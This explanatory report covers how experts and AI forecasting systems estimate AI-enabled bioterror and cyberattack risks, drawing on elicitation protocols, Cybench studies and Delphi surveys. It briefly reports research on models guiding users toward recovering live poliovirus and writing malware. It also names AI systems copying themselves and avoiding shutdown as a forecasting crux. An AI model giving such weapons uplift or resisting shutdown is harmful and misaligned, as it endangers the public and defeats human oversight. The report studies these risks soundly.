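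AI could weaken this argument because a model, unlike a document, can answer questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next, which is part of what a mentor does. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey that challenges the importance of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey report that current models can guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, the case Vogel studied. Anterola and colleagues also mention systems that combine AI with smart glasses and robots to help people in the laboratory.

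People may still be unable to follow good guidance, as the novices in Active Site's trial showed. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon. They conclude that the practical barriers still hold but are weakening, so any reassurance they offer must be rechecked as the technology changes. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, although nobody has measured how fast the barriers are weakening.

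AI's effect on an attack's chance of success depends on which step it helps with as much as on how much it helps. If an attacker already has a 50% chance of completing the planning, perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Help with a step that succeeds 2% of the time could multiply that chance by up to 50. Most tests of models measure knowledge, which is used mainly in planning and designing an attack. Far fewer tests cover the later, practical stages.

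The effect of organisation is harder to judge, because a lone attacker with an AI model avoids the secrecy and quarrels of a group like Aum Shinrikyo but has nobody to share the manual work with.

### One estimate taken apart

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), put a number on every link for one narrow threat. It is the risk that a single person, or a very small group, engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He drew on case studies, comparisons with other kinds of event, a forecasting survey and interviews, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is among the people he thanks for discussions. His model multiplies these quantities:

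- the number of people of a given type, such as biologists with a doctorate or science graduates
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- an allowance for those whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helped with planning. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk would rise only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people wouldn't be specialists, and Righetti thinks each of them would be less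 likely to try than a biologist.

Breaking the estimate into parts shows which judgements it depends on. Righetti assumes that AI would make more people capable and also double the share of non-specialists who would make an attempt. His central values imply that without this doubling, the risk with AI would be roughly 40% to 50% lower. No biology test can show whether the doubling is right, because it is about what would tempt a would-be terrorist. The likely death toll is also very uncertain, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million.

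Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without the AI capability and 0.6% with it, a little lower than Righetti's. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had given their estimates before seeing his, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

The main practical advantage of Righetti's method is that it lets people disagree with specific inputs. A police officer who thinks Righetti has the number of attempts wrong can change that figure alone in an online version of the model and see how much the result changes.

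### Why a panel needs several kinds of specialist

Anterola and colleagues argued in July 2026 that panels estimating AI's effect on biological risk need biosecurity specialists who can work out what a benchmark score means for real users, experts on biological weapons who can tell whether a scenario is realistic, and people from biodefence who know how well the barriers at each stage are likely to hold. These kinds of expertise match different rows of the table above, and if one is missing, someone else on the panel has to guess.

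Their main reason is the lack of data on biological attacks, which makes a panel's blind spots less likely to be discovered. Virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in Active Site's trial, which shows that even people with deep knowledge of a task can have such a blind spot.

The argument is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the accuracy of a mixed panel with that of a panel drawn from one profession. Variety also doesn't help much if the organisers ask everyone every question and give benchmark specialists, who may know nothing about terrorists, as much weight on attackers' motives as the people who study those motives.

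### What a non-expert can check alone

A reader without technical training can still check which rows of the table an account has skipped. Much of the coverage of Zero Energy moved from the test result to recent attacks on government departments without explaining whether those attackers had a comparable model or how they had got in. A reader could notice that omission. Reassuring accounts have gaps too. The absence of defenders in the test is a good reason to doubt that AI could defeat a well-staffed security team, but it doesn't reassure a company that has no such team.

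Comparing a news story with its source takes no expertise either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median was about 15 hours. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI used that description for the earlier, easier test.

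Unstated assumptions are harder to spot than missing steps. A reader can find them by asking what would have to be true for the stated harm to follow. In Zero Energy, for example, an attacker would have to be able to obtain the model with its safeguards off, and the model would have to run for 15 hours without anyone interrupting it. The reader may not know how likely either condition is, but can now ask someone who does about that specific condition.

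A reader can also ask what the source stands to gain. AISI's budget depends on ministers believing that AI is worth testing, security firms sell protection, and an AI developer might benefit from seeming either powerful or safe. These incentives don't make a claim false, but they make an admission against the source's own interest more valuable as evidence. For example, AISI disclosed the setup error in its own test, and it commissioned the trial that found little benefit to human hackers.

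These checks work less well on a careful account that states every step and assumption. Righetti's model would pass all of them, but a reader would still need a specialist to say whether 1% of science graduates could make a virus today, as he assumes, or only 0.1%.

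## Structured elicitation and what it adds to untrained judgement

Someone has to estimate numbers such as the share of science graduates who could make a virus, and one specialist's guess may be badly wrong. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining numerical estimates from several experts where data are lacking. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades. It also records who estimated what and why, which a legislator doesn't get from a conversation with one adviser.

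### The four steps of the IDEA protocol

Studies of AI risk have used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues explain IDEA in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018).

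In the first step, each expert reads the material and answers alone, so the most senior person in the room can't set the number for everyone else. For a quantity, such as how many hospitals will suffer a certain kind of attack next year, the expert gives four numbers in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two

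Starting with the extremes makes people think about both ends before they settle on a figure. The fourth number is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the truth usually give one that is too narrow. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues let epidemiologists and ecologists choose their own range and then say how sure they were of it. When the researchers converted the answers to 80% ranges, 68% of the ranges contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies. For the probability of a single event, the guide drops the fourth number.

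The experts then discuss their answers with a facilitator, but they don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to reveal whether people have read the question differently, or whether one of them knows something the others don't. Afterwards everyone answers again in private, which lets people change their minds without losing face and ignore a forceful colleague without an argument. Finally, the organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

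In an invented example, three experts estimate how many hospitals in a country will suffer an AI-assisted ransomware attack next year. They have different levels of confidence in their ranges, so the organiser first converts each one to an 80% confidence range. To do this, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 and divides by the expert's percentage confidence.

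| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80% | 20 to 80 |
| Expert 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 60% | 25 to 65 |
| Expert 3 | 10 | 80 | 200 | 100% | 24 to 176 |
| Average | | 55 | | | 23 to 107 |

Expert 2 was only 60% sure of their range, so scaling it to 80% confidence makes it wider. The lower end becomes 45 − (45 − 30) × 80/60 = 25. The group's answer is 55 hospitals, with a range of 23 to 107. A health ministry might care more about the upper end of 107 than the estimate of 55, since it has to prepare for a bad year.

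Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can hide disagreement. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 90 to 100, the averaged range is 50 to 60, which both experts think is probably wrong. The organiser could instead pool their full distributions, which would show two peaks.

Like a simple median, the procedure can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the virologists who overestimated the novices in Active Site's trial had discussed the question among themselves and answered again, they might have become more confident in roughly the same estimate.

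### From a hacking test to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) was an early use of IDEA on AI risk. It addressed what a test score means for a real attack, which is the first question in the chain from capability to harm. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts about five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's time on each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five chosen exercises.

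In the scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to get into a large American company. The experts judged one step of the attack, creating working malware. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success at this step if that exercise was the hardest its AI model could solve. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters for another study.

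The workshop lasted two hours. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to answer again. Nine people attended and two left halfway through. The researchers later dropped two others who had misunderstood the question, so the estimates for the harder exercises come from five people.

The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest exercises, they said 40% to 65%. The second range is wide mostly because the experts worked in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. These are the answers for the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

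| | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| Expert 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| Expert 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| Expert 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| Expert 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

After discussion, the answers in group A were within 5 points of one another instead of 20, and those in group B were identical. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. The average of all five final answers was 48%, which was not close to any of them.

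A legislator would learn more from the two groups' arguments than from the 48%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that writing malware for a real attack involves many messy, connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles shows little about a model's ability to handle them. A study of people attempting realistic attacks could help settle this key disagreement.

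If the organisers had convened only group A, they would have reported 58% with hardly any disagreement, and if they had convened only group B, they would have reported 33% with no disagreement. Agreement within a single panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. The groups' first answers already differed, so it isn't clear how much of the final gap came from discussion and how much from who was in each group.

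The discussions did seem to catch at least one mistake. On the easiest exercise, one expert lowered their answer from 75% to 30%. The expert recorded no reason, but 75% looks like a misreading for a model that can do seven minutes of a hacker's work.

Other features of the workshop probably influenced the answers. The exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they had felt inclined to raise their estimates a little each time. The 25% baseline may also have kept estimates low. Some participants answered 25.5% or 25.1%, which looks more like a small adjustment to the baseline than an independent estimate. Participants also asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were at using AI and how long they had. The scenario didn't include these details, so each expert assumed something different. A non-expert could have spotted those gaps by reading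 the scenario beforehand.

### Nine attack models and simulated experts

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to state espionage. A model with ten factors, each judged at five levels of AI ability, would require 50 estimates from every expert, plus a range around each. Nine security experts gave such estimates for one of the models in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

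For the other eight, the researchers used language models instructed to play experts with different backgrounds. One human expert read the models' estimates and flagged any that seemed implausible.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many groups would attempt an attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attempts could rise a hundredfold. Specialists in attack techniques also have little reason to know how many criminals would take up a new tool. Because the model multiplies its factors, disagreement about the number of attempts produces a proportional disagreement about total damage. The experts' estimates spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable.

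The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower. They therefore predicted less total damage, and the difference grew as the imagined AI improved. Their ranges were also narrower, but that is no reason to trust them more. Similar models can make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine may be closer to one independent opinion than to nine. Whether the humans or the models were more accurate is unknown, because there is no measured value for the damage they were estimating.

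The same problem affects the whole approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to check such models properly. It suggests reviewing a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage if the yearly figures don't change. That would catch a gross error, but the existing cost of cybercrime is so uncertain that a model could be wrong by a factor of two or three without anyone noticing. As of late 2026, no one seems to have compared the estimates in either study with real attacks, and even the 25% that the workshop started from was a judgement.

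### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The two-hour workshop on Cybench gave every expert's answer the same weight. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts first and giving more weight to those who do well.

In Cooke's method, experts answer a set of questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a range they are 90% sure contains it. The organiser then calculates a calibration score, which measures how well the expert's stated probabilities fit the results, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a threshold.

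Suppose Clara's 90% ranges contain the true answer for nine questions out of ten, and David's contain it for only four. If David's ranges really had a 90% chance of being right, and the questions were independent, he would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke's method therefore gives him almost no weight, whatever his title. An expert who gave enormous ranges would be right nearly every time but would score poorly on information, which measures how narrow the ranges are. Most of the weight goes to people like Clara, provided their ranges are reasonably narrow.

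Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated the experts' weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on calibration alone. That matters for catastrophes, because a government that fears being caught unprepared may prefer a wide range that includes the disaster to a narrow one that leaves it out.

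Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked specialists to predict how well they and their peers would do on questions in their field. The specialists largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did. Qualifications and experience, which committees usually look at when choosing a witness, weren't much help either. The study compared specialists with one another, so it doesn't suggest that a committee would do as well with people who know nothing about the subject.

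#### Test questions for AI threats

A useful test question has an answer that the expert can't already know, and takes the same kind of reasoning as the question that the organiser really cares about. A virologist's knowledge of viral proteins would make a poor test for forecasting novices. For AI threats, suitable questions might include:

- how a new model will score on a test that nobody has published yet
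- what share of participants will succeed in a laboratory or hacking trial whose results are still secret
- how many months will pass before an open-weight model matches today's best model on a set of cyber tasks
- what share of last quarter's ransomware attacks began with a stolen password
- how long hospitals took to restore their services after recent attacks

An expert could do well on the first question and badly on the fourth, so separate weights for questions about models, attackers and defenders would make sense. The questions should also come from many different events. With the 12 questions about Active Site's trial, one lucky guess could earn a high score. If a model simulates the experts, the answers must be newer than its training data, or the test will measure memory.

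No such list of calibration questions covers the last link in a catastrophic scenario, because nobody can set ten questions about past AI-assisted epidemics. An expert who is well calibrated on ransomware might not be well calibrated on pandemics. Cooke's method would still improve the inputs to the earlier links, where Righetti's model and the cyber models need numbers.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

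A much larger study left out detailed scenarios so that it could cover the whole field. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

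For each of 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-designed weapons, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Between rounds, they saw how others had answered and why. They did all this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would adopt no new safeguards and then that they would adopt practical, affordable ones.

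| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

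These are the five risks with the highest average severity. Their scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The results were somewhat different when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%.

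#### Reading the catastrophe figures

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy or privacy. The tournament on threats to humanity counted an event only if it killed about 800 million people, so the two sets of estimates don't show that experts have become far more alarmed.

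The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, AI would only have to raise that by 4% to add $100 billion over five years. The study doesn't specify whether gradual losses like these should count. Some experts may have had a single disaster in mind and others a slow accumulation, but the study averaged their answers together.

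It is also tempting to combine the 18 risks. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way because the risks are connected. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one event could count twice. Support theory also gives reason for caution, because people who judge a list of dangers one at a time tend to give probabilities that add up to too much, and most of these experts judged risks in which they specialised.

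The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. The researchers deliberately chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that the panel may be less well calibrated as a result.

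#### Where the experts still disagreed

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without precedents, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. They agreed much more about who was exposed and who should act. They rated the public and the users of AI as the most vulnerable, and mostly held governments and the developers of general-purpose models responsible.

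Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement in those ratings. Who is vulnerable to a risk is largely a factual question, which better evidence could settle. Whether a company that rents out computing power shares the blame for what its customers do is largely a question of values, which a legislator has as much standing to answer as the panel does.

A policymaker can use the study as a checklist of what specialists worry about and as evidence that they expect safeguards to help, but not to draw fine distinctions between the top risks. The 12% and 7% in the last column are also hard to compare, because each expert had to imagine what "practical" safeguards would be.

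### Searching for cruxes

A small group with more time might settle the worst cases even if discussion in a large group doesn't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were all domain experts, while the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

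The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence even on the worried group's change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

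Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The worried group and the sceptics mostly disagreed about what would happen next, and how fast. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction and a halving of the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what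 happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

#### How much a crux can do

The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair, which was 22.7 percentage points, by an average of about 1.2 points.

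An example from the study shows why the effect is so small. Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The discovery would more than triple this person's estimate but leave it far below 20%, and they think the discovery probably won't happen. If one question were likely to resolve the disagreement, the two groups' estimates would already have been closer together.

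The search was still useful because it showed which evidence each side would accept. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real demonstration of harmful behaviour, although a break-in is different from a system resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether the sceptics respond as they said they would.

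Some of the sceptics thought the disagreement mattered less for policy than it seemed to. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance. This argument is easier to accept for minor precautions than for drastic ones, such as stopping AI development for a decade.

### When a vote share looks like a probability

The wording of one question can mislead readers of an otherwise careful study. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced early results from its monthly panel on AI. It said the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI would do years of research in days and outperform any human software engineer.

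The panel hadn't answered that question. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, because people might disagree then about which one had come true. Someone who answers 23% is predicting a share of votes. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

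The share of a panel expected to choose an answer can differ greatly from the probability that it will be the most popular answer. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, and the polls are usually accurate to within a point or two, the candidate's chance of winning is close to 100%. Similarly, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel, the optimists about AI, will choose "rapid" might think there is almost no chance of it being the most popular choice. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both experts would give 23% as the expected share.

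The readers who found the error compared the summary with the question the experts had been asked, which requires no knowledge of AI. Readers can only make this check if the organisers publish the exact wording, which is a good reason to distrust a survey when they don't.

### AI systems as forecasters

Convening a panel takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, but a non-expert can now ask an AI forecasting system a question and get an answer the same day. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes these systems as ordinary models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that takes them through a long research process. Their forecasts also include the reasoning, so a user can check the facts behind them.

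On ordinary questions, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people. The evidence comes from two sources with different weaknesses.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has questions about data series such as share prices and about events on which people are betting. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means the test found no clear difference in accuracy, though one may still exist. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

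In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. It says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while in practice they work in teams, which are more accurate. It also suspects the AI systems of copying betting odds. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the odds on each question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point about copying is important for threat scenarios. A system that copies betting odds is still useful where a market exists, but few people are betting on the steps of an AI-assisted epidemic.

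Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professionals compete against AI systems on the same new questions. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better than a team of the ten best systems. The results come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
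| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap almost closed within a year. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could really have been ahead. Good Judgment's statement that the professionals have won every season "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. Individual people still held the top four places in the summer, but an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest, on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

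*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the companies building AI forecasting systems, argues that the systems' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. In half an hour, a system can do work that would take him a week, such as reading election results in Amharic. This makes the systems well suited to finding base rates, which non-experts often lack the time or knowledge to look up.

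#### Questions that threat scenarios raise

Most threat scenarios need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a serious attack if a certain model becomes freely available. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in 2026. This account of their opinions is second-hand, and the institute was still working on a better test.

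Policymakers usually want to know what a policy would cause, which is harder still to judge. Suppose a system forecasts that a large AI-assisted attack in 2028 is more likely if Congress passes a safety law in 2027. That conditional forecast could be good even if the law wouldn't cause attacks, because a wave of smaller attacks would make both the law and the large attack more likely. The institute is studying the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can go back, change one decision and see what happens.

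Like human superforecasters, the systems have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Telling a system to assume fast progress apparently doesn't fix this, because the system just raises all its AI-related numbers without working out what would follow. Nobody has been able to test the systems on forecasts for decades ahead.

A non-expert can at least check whether a system's answers fit together. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that a capability will arrive, a 10% chance of serious harm if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of harm must then be:

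0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%

If the system gives 2% when asked separately, at least one of its four answers is wrong. The user can also ask for the chance that the harm won't happen, or describe the scenario in more and less detail, to see whether the answer changes without good reason. Psychologists found these errors in people, and a user can ask a machine the same question twenty times without boredom affecting its answers. A system that passes these checks could still be wrong about all four numbers.

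These systems are most useful to a legislator for the parts of a scenario that have dates, data and precedents, such as the number of ransomware attacks next quarter. For the other parts, they can suggest which facts to ask a specialist about. A randomised trial could test whether people judge threats better with such a system, with one group of officials using it and another using only the internet, like the novices in Active Site's laboratory.
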